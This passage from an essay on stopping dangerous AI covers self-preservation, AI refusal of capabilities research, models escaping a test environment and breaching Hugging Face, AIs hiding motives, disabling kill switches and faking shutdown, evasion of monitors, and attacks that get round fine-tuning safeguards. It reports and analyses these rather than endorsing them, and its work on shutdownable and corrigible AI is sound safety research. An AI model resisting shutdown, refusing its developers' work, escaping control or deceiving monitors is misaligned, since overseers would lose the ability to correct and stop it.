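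The attacker also has to fear that war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that did enough damage. In the game, if State B expected such a response and valued an attack at only 20, it would wait whenever *p* was above 25 percent.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a US superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will use sabotage to delay the American project by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three will happen. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are roughly right, a government planning a protector AI couldn't safely assume either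 that others would attack it or that they would leave it alone.

### Surviving a rival's AI instead of attacking it

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because they don't trust each other enough to rely on promises, he focuses mostly on resilience, including better cybersecurity, dispersed and protected data centres, and the ability to retaliate after an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

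Resilience changes the first-strike game a great deal. Suppose State B could survive a broken promise with a payoff of 40 instead of 0. Waiting would then be worth

80*p* + 40 × (1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*,

and State B would wait whenever *p* was above 25 percent, down from 62.5. It would no longer have to think the promise was even probably true. James Fearon's contribution to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection gives some support for this. He argues that AGI is unlikely to make a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power possible, so State B might keep its nuclear deterrent even after losing its AI.

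However, if State B's defences are resilient enough to make waiting safe, they may also protect its AI from removal, and the plan would then fail the condition of ability.

### Retiring both systems together

The states could instead agree to shut down their dangerous systems at the same time, so that neither would have to attack the other or trust it with a monopoly. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using game theory and finds that risks shared by all sides, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

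Each state would be tempted to keep a hidden system. With payoffs like those in the first game, joint retirement gives each state 80, while a state that cheats gets 100 if it succeeds and perhaps 40 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability *v*, cheating is worth 100 − 60*v* on average, which is less than 80 when *v* is above one third. Imperfect inspections can therefore make cheating unattractive. But a state that valued joint retirement at only 50 would cheat unless the probability of being caught was above five sixths.

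Retiring the systems in stages would limit what either side could lose at each step, but the last stage would still be dangerous. Suppose each state declares 100,000 chips and State A secretly keeps another 2,000. At the start, the hidden chips give State A a lead of 2 percent. After both states have destroyed everything they declared, State A has the only chips left. The closer the states get to complete removal, the greater the advantage a hidden reserve gives, and the better their verification has to be (see "Proving that an AI has been deleted").

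Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. The MIRI essay suggests setting limits much earlier, on chip factories and large data centres, which are easier to monitor than an AI's capabilities. States would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, but they would have fewer dangerous systems to retire.

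*AI 2027*, a work of fiction by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), gives a detailed example of joint retirement. It imagines the next few years of AI development and has two endings. In the ending where the United States slows down, the American and Chinese superintelligences design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Consensus-1 replaces both superintelligences, with one copy in each country. Factories on both sides make chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and the two countries install them in their robots and drones at the same time so that neither gains by backing out at the last moment.

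Simultaneous replacement is a sensible answer to the problem of who disarms first. Trust is still a problem in the story, because no human can check that Consensus-1 will work as promised. The Americans rely on their AI, which is loyal to them, while the Chinese government relies on an AI that has secretly bargained away the government's interests. In the story's other ending, both countries' AIs are misaligned, and the successor they build together wipes out humanity.

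Consensus-1 also has no end date. After the two older AIs are gone, it stays on to enforce the treaty, as a guardian that two states own instead of one.

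## Models, chips and services with a built-in stop

The treaty chips in *AI 2027* are fictional, but engineers and lawmakers have proposed real ways to stop AIs whose goals, unlike those of a shutdown-seeking AI, favor staying on. A *kill switch* stops an AI on command or when a set condition is met, without relying on the AI's own motives. Developers can build one into a model's weights, the chips that run it, or the service through which people use it.

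### Models that break when someone retrains them

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it for a new task. This *fine-tuning* takes much less data and computing power than training a model from scratch, so a released model can save an attacker a lot of work. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues tried to remove this advantage for harmful tasks.

They compare two attackers who have the same small set of examples. One fine-tunes the released model, and the other fine-tunes a model whose weights are random. If the first reaches a performance of *P* and the second a performance of *R*, the released model is worth

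*P* − *R*

to an attacker. The defence succeeds if this is zero or less for the harmful task and the model still does its intended job.

The training software repeatedly simulates an attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps and measures how well the copy does. Then it adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while also training them on the intended task.

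Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The intended task was identifying a person's profession from a short biography, and the blocked task was identifying the person's gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. The protected model was hardly more useful to the attacker than one with random weights, however many examples the attacker had. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to protect the model, even though the attacker took up to 1,000. An older method, which strips information about gender from the model without simulating fine-tuning, gave no protection.

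This was demonstrated on one small model, and the designers had to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Modern language models can do a huge number of harmful tasks, so *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that makes a model lose general ability when someone fine-tunes it for harmful tasks.

Training reduces a model's error step by step. The *gradient* is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. Let *h* be the gradient for harmful examples and *b* the gradient for ordinary ones. A small fine-tuning step of size *s* on harmful examples changes the error on ordinary examples by about

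−*s* × |*h*| × |*b*| × cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the model's ordinary error falls too. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposing directions. Suppose both gradients have length 1, the step size is 0.1 and the cosine is −0.5. Each step then lowers the harmful error by about 0.1 but raises the ordinary error by about 0.05. The attacker teaches the model to give harmful answers and ruins it at the same time.

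SEAM also increases the model's error on harmful answers before any attack, so that an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in taking them. To keep the model usable, SEAM trains it to refuse harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left out the refusal training, the model did little better than guessing even before an attack. When they left out the opposing gradients instead, attacks no longer harmed the model's general ability.

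Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The protection reduced its average score on four standard tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and people could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks about as well as before. The researchers then attacked this model and models protected by five earlier defences. All the defences resisted mild attacks. Under stronger attacks, most of the earlier ones failed and left the attacker with a capable, harmful model, while the SEAM model's performance collapsed.

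In a harder test, they trained the protection on seven categories of harmful content and attacked with seven others. Both scores below are percentages.

| Attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | General ability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

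Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 percent and its general ability is above 30 percent. In their main tests, only the mildest attack produced such a model, because it was too gentle to trigger the collapse. SEAM still helped, since the same attack made the unprotected model much more harmful. But the collapse is a poor defence against an attacker who needs only a slightly harmful model.

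Wang and colleagues cite several later studies in which most defences of this kind failed against more intensive fine-tuning, and they say the 2022 method has the same weakness. They haven't tested SEAM on very large models, and they leave open whether attackers could design fine-tuning that gets around it.

Both methods damage a model only when somebody fine-tunes it for a harmful purpose, and they damage only the fine-tuned copy. An attacker who kept the original file can start again. Despite their names, neither method makes a running AI end itself. A runaway AI that used its weights unchanged would never trigger the collapse, however much harm it did. The methods protect released weights from misuse, which is a different problem from removing a rival AI.

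### Chips with an expiring licence

A stop in the chip works on whatever model the chip is running. The best-known proposal comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In January 2024, CNAS (2024) proposed giving the chips in data centres an operating licence. Such a licence could work as follows:

1. The issuer writes a short file that allows one particular chip to run for, say, 30 days.
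2. The issuer signs the file with a secret key. The chip contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one.
3. The chip checks the file and runs normally.
4. Before the 30 days are over, the owner asks for a new licence, and the issuer grants it if the owner has kept to the terms.
5. If no valid licence arrives in time, the chip blocks its own essential operations until it gets one.

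Expiring licences have an important advantage over switches that need a command. An AI can keep running by blocking a shutdown command, but it shuts itself down if it blocks the renewal of its licence.

The length of a chip's licence is a compromise between stopping a runaway AI quickly and keeping chips running when the issuer's computers fail. Suppose chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread end dates. If the issuer refuses to renew them, the chips run for another 15 days on average, which is plenty of time for a runaway AI to act. Chips with 24-hour licences would all stop within a day, but they would also all stop if the issuer's computers failed for two days. The same failure would stop only about 7 percent of the chips with 30-day licences.

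Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. CNAS would link early licences to the terms of American export licences, which would give the United States much control over chips abroad. Several parties could share the control instead. If every renewal needed signatures from both the United States and China, either government could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, the two governments could stop the chips only by both refusing. Requiring both signatures would suit two states that each feared the other's AI, and would be a way to build the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. But it would also let either state shut down the other's economy.

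Parts of the technology already exist. Later in 2024, CNAS pointed to the Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that lets only legitimate system software run on the device. CNAS thinks manufacturers could soon install an early version of the licence on exported AI chips by updating their *firmware*, the basic software built into a chip. But according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, CNAS says today's systems would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

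A built-in stop is hard to protect because the owner has the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, as an open problem. A licence check in firmware may have a single weak point, and an owner who defeats the check gets a chip that never expires. A stronger design would spread thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each checking the licence separately, but manufacturers could include these only in future chips. A tamper-evident seal might deter an owner who wants to cheat in secret, but it wouldn't deter a state willing to cheat openly.

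Chip licences could stop a runaway AI without anyone having to find it. If the issuer stopped renewing all licences, the AI would stop on every chip that had the mechanism. The plan would meet the condition of identification only by giving up restraint, because it would also stop everything else running on those chips, including weather models and hospital systems.

Chips without the mechanism would keep working. If every new AI chip had it from tomorrow, and the number of chips in the world doubled every year, one chip in eight would still lack it after three years. According to Axios, CNAS says countries would have to coordinate to make sure all the most advanced chips had the mechanism.

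Licences could also give a protector AI an end date that didn't depend on its cooperation, as long as it needed licensed chips. But an AI that could break into every rival's computers might be able to break into the issuer's too. The issuer could keep the key on a machine with no network connection, but somebody would still have to operate that machine, and the AI might deceive or persuade them.

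### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress.

The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

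After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to limit the AI or shut it down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The incidents that would allow an order are:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
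- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company that violated the law would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from its AI in 25 days. A much richer company might prefer paying the fine to shutting down.

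The order would require the company to preserve the weights and the records of what the AI had been doing, which investigators would need. Because the order would not remove the AI, the bill would deliberately leave the condition of completeness unmet.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. That exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines one such kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But an unreleased model earns nothing, so it might not meet the revenue threshold. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill would require the department to update its definitions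 of covered companies and systems every year.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but would let the company decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill quickly in September through a procedure that needs every senator's consent. Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

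Other proposals would cover more than AI systems already in use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Computer Weekly reports that the British Labour MP Alex Sobel supported an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres as well as models in an emergency. Turning off a data centre could stop an AI whose developer was abroad, but only if the data centre was in Britain.

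### Switches that companies build for themselves

OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the reasoning that OpenAI's agents write as they work, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would presumably remove the wait.

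Half an hour may be short enough for some threats. In that time, an AI could copy less than a quarter of a one-terabyte model at a billion bits per second, but it could copy the whole model twice over a connection ten times as fast. OpenAI says that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after the incident, when it already knew what the system should have caught.

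Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in all ten trials, while half of the attacks went undetected in every trial. An automatic switch connected to such a monitor would be fast, but it would often fail to trigger because the monitor had missed the attack.

The switch might also stop a lot of harmless work. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and ten of them are dangerous. If its monitor catches half the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, the switch will stop about 1,000 harmless sessions and 5 dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, but dangerous sessions are presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. A company can tolerate 1,000 interrupted sessions a day more easily than 1,000 shutdowns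 of its whole service, which is a good reason to stop single agents where possible.

Companies can also buy a kill switch for AI agents that run inside their organisation. CrowdStrike, an American security company, announced one in November 2026. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the switch terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the organisation's network. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that identifying the right agent in time is harder than stopping it.

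### Which copies each stop can reach

None of these stops can reach every copy of an AI. What they can reach depends on where the AI is.

| Where the AI is | Shutdown by the company | Refusal to renew chip licences |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's own servers | Stops it | Stops it if the chips have the mechanism |
| On other machines, with licensed chips | No effect | Stops it |
| On other machines, with old or altered chips | No effect | No effect |
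| In storage | Leaves the file intact | Leaves the file intact |

A company's switch is therefore most useful for models whose weights only the company has. If a company has published its weights, it can obey a shutdown order in full while thousands of other people keep running the model. Lieu seems to be thinking mainly of models with unpublished weights. In August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quoted him as saying that advanced models of this kind were already hacking other companies without permission.

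A closed model could also escape. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that clever models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. Copying is the most serious of these for a company's switch, because even a working switch would stop only the copy the company controls. The company would have to use the switch before the AI copied itself elsewhere, when there might be little evidence that anything was wrong.

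### Misuse and interrupted services

A government that can shut down an AI for safety could also do it for political reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety.

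The bill contains some protection against misuse. The order has to be proportionate to the incident, the Secretary has to report it to Congress, and the company can challenge it in a federal appeals court. But an internal appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and a court might take weeks or months to decide. The definition of a loss of control is also very broad. AI agents often do things that nobody intended, and almost any such mistake might count if the Secretary wanted it to. A narrower definition, perhaps one that required evidence of serious danger, would make misuse harder without much affecting the response to real emergencies. Thierer's other worry applies to almost any safety standard, including those for brakes and fire exits, so it seems a weak reason to have no standard at all.

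Kennedy's bill avoids giving the government this power, but a company loses money whenever it shuts down its own product, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. Criminals and foreign states could misuse a switch too. Vermeer worried that a runaway AI might use the kill switch in digital vermin to disable them, and a central switch for a widely used AI would be just as attractive to an attacker. With chip licences, an attacker could cause chaos without the secret key by keeping the issuer offline until the licences ran out.

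The other main objection is that somebody may switch off the AI while people depend on it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the House bill, a company that earned less than $500 million from such software wouldn't have to. But if the software relied on a large model from another company, an order against that company could still leave doctors without the software.

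IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the same concern about critical services. The House bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. These are sensible answers, provided that the backup exists before the emergency and doesn't have the same fault. A hospital that had never practised working without its AI might find that its planned backup didn't work.

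Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggested to IT Brew that organisations give their agents credentials that expire. An agent would lose access to each system after a set time unless somebody renewed the credential, much like a chip without a new licence. Because this would happen routinely, to one agent at a time, an organisation would soon discover which of its services couldn't run without the AI, and could fix them before anyone had to shut down everything at once.

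## Whether an AI can be trusted to end itself

A built-in stop works only if the AI can't bypass it, and an AI that can disable every rival in the world probably could. Whether such an AI ended itself would then depend on its goals. People would have to judge those goals before launching it, and seeing it remove its rivals would give them little evidence of whether it would end itself.

### Why removing rivals proves little

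An AI that sincerely wants to protect people has a reason to remove rival AIs. So does an AI that wants the world to itself. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what follows. Suppose that developers are 80 percent sure that their AI is trustworthy, and that trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs alike would remove their rivals 95 percent of the time. After the removal, the probability that the AI is trustworthy is

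(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.8,

which is what it was before.

If the AI goes ahead with the removal, the developers might even have to become less confident that it is trustworthy, because a trustworthy AI could refuse to start a removal that would endanger hospitals. If trustworthy AIs went ahead only 80 percent of the time, and untrustworthy ones still went ahead 95 percent of the time, the probability that the AI is trustworthy would drop to 77 percent.

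Self-termination is much better evidence of trustworthiness, because an AI that wants control would lose it by ending itself. Suppose a trustworthy AI would end itself 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 5 percent of the time. If we initially thought the AI was 80 percent likely to be trustworthy, seeing it end itself would raise that probability to 99 percent. Seeing it stay on would lower the probability to 17 percent. But this evidence arrives too late, since by then the AI is either gone or has no rivals left to oppose it.

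An untrustworthy AI could also fake its own end and leave a hidden copy running. If untrustworthy AIs appeared to end themselves 60 percent of the time, seeing an AI appear to end itself would raise the probability that it is trustworthy to only 86 percent, unless people could check for copies (see "Proving that an AI has been deleted").

### Rivalry between AIs

An AI that wants control has to choose when to try for it. Waiting lets it grow stronger, but it also gives people time to build more AIs with other goals. Suppose that its chance of overpowering humanity is 1 percent now and doubles every year, while the number of AIs, starting with this one, grows by half every year. Suppose also that after humanity's defeat the AIs fight one another, each with an equal chance of winning. After six years, the AI has a 64 percent chance of defeating humanity, but there are about 11 AIs, so its chance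 of gaining control is under 6 percent. If people asked it to remove the other AIs first, that chance would be 64 percent.

The numbers are invented, but an untrustworthy AI would gain a lot from the job of protector, so it has a strong reason to seem suitable. It could begin by reporting dangerous AIs to its developers. Each report, even if entirely true, would remove a competitor and earn the AI some trust.

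The competitors include newer versions of the same AI. If a company changes its model's goals slightly in an update, the old version may lose almost as much from being replaced as from losing to an unrelated AI. A protector ordered to remove any dangerous AI that people are about to build might decide that its own replacement is dangerous.

AIs with different goals might agree to divide the world according to their strength instead of fighting, especially if they could inspect each other's code to check each other's promises. An untrustworthy protector might therefore secretly spare a rival. If such deals meant that untrustworthy AIs completed the removal only 70 percent of the time, a verified removal would be slight evidence of good faith, raising its probability from 80 to 84 percent.

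### An AI that declines to build a stronger one

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that some AIs might limit their own power. He starts with a model called a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones have, and adds an AI that wants only to make paperclips and starts with no power.

Gans assumes that the paperclip AI can become powerful only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use all available resources to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the specialist on. It would switch on an AI that does research, because that AI couldn't take its resources by force. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to trade for whatever it needed,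 so it couldn't make people worse off.

As Gans acknowledges, the conclusion depends on the AI being unable to grow more powerful by changing itself while keeping its original goals. The AI also has to think the specialist is very unlikely to share its goal. An AI that could make 100 paperclips alone, or 10,000 in total with a specialist that shared its goal, should take the risk if it sees more than a 1 percent chance that the specialist would share the goal.

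One objection to Gans's argument is that the paperclip AI might design a specialist AI that collects resources, hands them over and then stops. Gans doubts that the specialist would stop, because switching off is irreversible and it might be needed again. It might even gather more power in case it needed that later. The same reasoning applies to a protector AI, which might also be needed again. People who built one would be in the same position as the paperclip AI, except that Gans's paperclip AI recognises the risk and doesn't switch the specialist on.

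### Refusing to build successors

The forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes a case for similar restraint, addressed largely to future AIs. A model that helps with capabilities research, which is work on making AI more capable, is building its own replacement. That replacement may not share its goals, because the company will try to give each new model goals that suit the company.

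Commenters on the post describe tabletop exercises in which people played AIs and governments. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to make themselves rapidly more intelligent because they didn't think they could control the result. In another, the American AI refused to do any more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge of the company, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

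If real AIs refused like this, people would find it harder to rebuild what a protector had removed. But the post concedes that a company could keep retraining a model until it complied. A commenter adds that an AI might go ahead, as people do, because a competitor will if it doesn't. Another thinks an AI could improve itself fairly safely because it has its own program and the process that created it to work with, an advantage people lack when they build an AI.

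Refusal is also poor evidence that an AI would end itself. The misaligned AIs in the exercise refused in order to protect their own goals, and the American AI used its refusal to gain influence over who ran the company. An AI that decides for itself which orders to refuse might also refuse to shut down.

One commenter imagines an AI that wants to be alive in 10,000 years. To make sure it was never replaced, it would have to stop all dangerous AI research and every attempt to shut it down, which roughly amounts to taking over the world. Or it could sacrifice itself to stop the research, and hope that grateful people would one day revive it. An AI that chose the second option might remove its rivals and then shut itself down as planned. But it would want somebody to keep its weights, so it would have a motive to violate the condition of completeness.

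### Compensating an AI for being shut down

People could also end the AI themselves when its work was done, provided that it let them. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues asked for an AI that is ready to be corrected or shut down. In Thorstad's summary, the AI should also avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve their control as the system develops.

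One method they examined is *utility indifference*, which compensates the AI for whatever it loses by shutting down. Let *U*ₙ be the value the AI puts on its normal work and *U*ₛ the value it puts on shutting down properly. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the AI gets *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it gets *U*ₛ plus a correction term,

*θ* = (expected *U*ₙ without a press) − (expected *U*ₛ after a press).

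Suppose the AI expects 100 from carrying on and 10 from shutting down. Without the correction, it would give up as much as 90 to keep people from pressing the button. If the correction adds 90 for shutting down, the AI gets 100 either way, so it has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button or to make them press it. A shutdown-seeking AI, by contrast, may misbehave to get people to press the button.

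But the AI also has no reason to keep the button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that it might find a use for the button's parts. If dismantling the button is worth 1 unit of utility to the AI, it will do so. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) says that an AI with this correction acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. A protector AI might never arrange for its robots to stop when it shuts down.

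Helper programs are a harder problem. Suppose the AI can build a helper that raises the value of its work from 100 to 105, and that making the helper obey the button too would lower that value by 1. The correction rises with the value of the work, so the AI gets 105 with a disobedient helper, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 104 with an obedient one. It therefore builds the disobedient helper, which keeps running after people press the button and the AI stops.

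*Human Control* (2023) describes a variant, causal indifference, that does give an AI reasons to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building disobedient helpers. But the paper reports that no algorithm developed by then met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a newer method, which developers could apply to any goal.

Developers could also build a deadline into the AI's goal, so that the AI prefers to shut down after a certain time. Thornley and colleagues credit this idea to Dalrymple (2022). They think a timer would help, but that any period long enough for the AI to be useful may be too long to be safe. A protector AI's deadline would have to allow enough time to finish removing the other AIs, including the time when the protector was most powerful.

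### The off-switch game

An AI might also accept shutdown because it thinks people know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models this with an AI that aims to satisfy its human operator's preferences but is unsure what they are. The AI can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the AI acts without asking, the expected value is

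0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the decision to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI does best by leaving the off-switch alone.

This works only if the AI already wants what the human wants. Gans points out that in that case there was no conflict of interest to begin with, and Thornley and colleagues say the approach seems to require solving the whole alignment problem.

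In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth disputes even the narrower result. Cases where the AI doesn't defer are easy to construct. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time. In the original example, deferring is still worth 4.6, far better than acting. But if the AI is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so it should ignore the off-switch. A protector AI that had just outwitted every other AI might reasonably trust its own judgement more than its operators'.

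Thorstad is more optimistic, because he thinks a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on is dangerous. He compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it when told to. An AI may likewise prefer to carry on until someone objects, and then prefer to stop. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to catastrophe. If the AI puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5 percent, carrying on is worth about 5. If an urgent request makes it raise that estimate to 5 percent, carrying on is worth about −40, so it stops.

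Thorstad assumes only that AIs will care enough about human preferences to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, not that they will always do what people want. This seems plausible for an ordinary assistant. A protector AI would have more reason to doubt an order to stop, because its enemies could send a false one. It would have to check that the order really came from its operators, and an AI that didn't want to stop could keep checking for a long time.

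### Training an AI to be neutral about its end

Thornley proposes training an AI to have no preference about when people shut it down. A *trajectory* is everything an AI does from its start to its shutdown. The AI should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, so that it does useful work, but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues define an AI as preferring one option to another if it always chooses that option, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random.

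They produce this behaviour with a reward they call DReST. The AI runs through the same situation many times, and its reward for each run depends partly on its earlier choices. The training software multiplies the reward by

0.9^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

where *N* is the number of times the AI has already chosen a trajectory of that length, *i* is the number of the current run and *k* is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths and the AI chose the longer one in its first run. In the second run, the multiplier is about 0.95 if it chooses the longer one again and about 1.05 if it switches. The AI would do best by alternating, but it can't tell which run it is in, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible in the time it has.

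Thornley and colleagues first tested this on simple agents that collected coins in a small grid. In their main example, each run lasted four steps, but entering one particular square added four more, enough to reach the most valuable coin. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward took the extra steps in nearly every run, while ten trained with DReST took them in about half. On a neutrality scale where 1 means choosing the two lengths equally often, the ordinary agents scored 0.20, equivalent to choosing one length about 97 percent of the time, and the DReST agents scored 0.99. Given the length they chose, the ordinary agents collected about 94 percent of the available value, and the DReST agents 90 percent.

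One objection is that a neutral AI might choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, which would make it useless. Thornley and colleagues reply that in the real world an AI can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. It can only change the probabilities, and it usually has to give something up to do so. A neutral AI is willing to leave its running time to chance, so it shouldn't give anything up to delay its shutdown. They describe their detailed argument for this as plausible but somewhat speculative.

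Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the method on neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In grids they hadn't seen before, DReST agents were 11 to 18 percent better than ordinary agents at collecting coins within the run length they chose. The researchers also trained two small language models, each with about 8 billion weights, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad option for a short run, and a good and a bad option for a long one. The models learned to choose the two good options about equally often.

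The researchers then gave the models 500 problems of a new kind, in which a model could give up points to make a longer run more likely. Suppose a short run earns 10 points and a long run 30, and both are equally likely, so the expected score is 20. If the model gives up 1 point to raise the chance of a long run to 80 percent, the expected score becomes 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 29 = 25. A model that only maximized expected points would make this trade. A neutral model wouldn't, because the trade leaves it with fewer points whether the run is short or long.

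The LessWrong version of *Towards shutdownable agents* gives the results. The percentages are the average probabilities that the models assigned to each choice.

| Model | Chooses a long run, before training | After | Pays to delay shutdown, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5 percent | 48.7 percent | 62.0 percent | 29.7 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9 percent | 50.2 percent | 41.8 percent | 22.7 percent |

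It is encouraging that the models became less willing to accept a loss to delay shutdown, since the training never covered such choices. A 23 to 30 percent chance of accepting one would still be far too high for a protector AI, although a model that always gave its most likely answer would have done so in less than 1 percent of the problems. Llama also overgeneralized from its training and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when this required no sacrifice or was better in every respect. The models were only choosing between options on a list, and none was running anywhere that it could have resisted a real shutdown.

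### What neutrality would cost a protector AI

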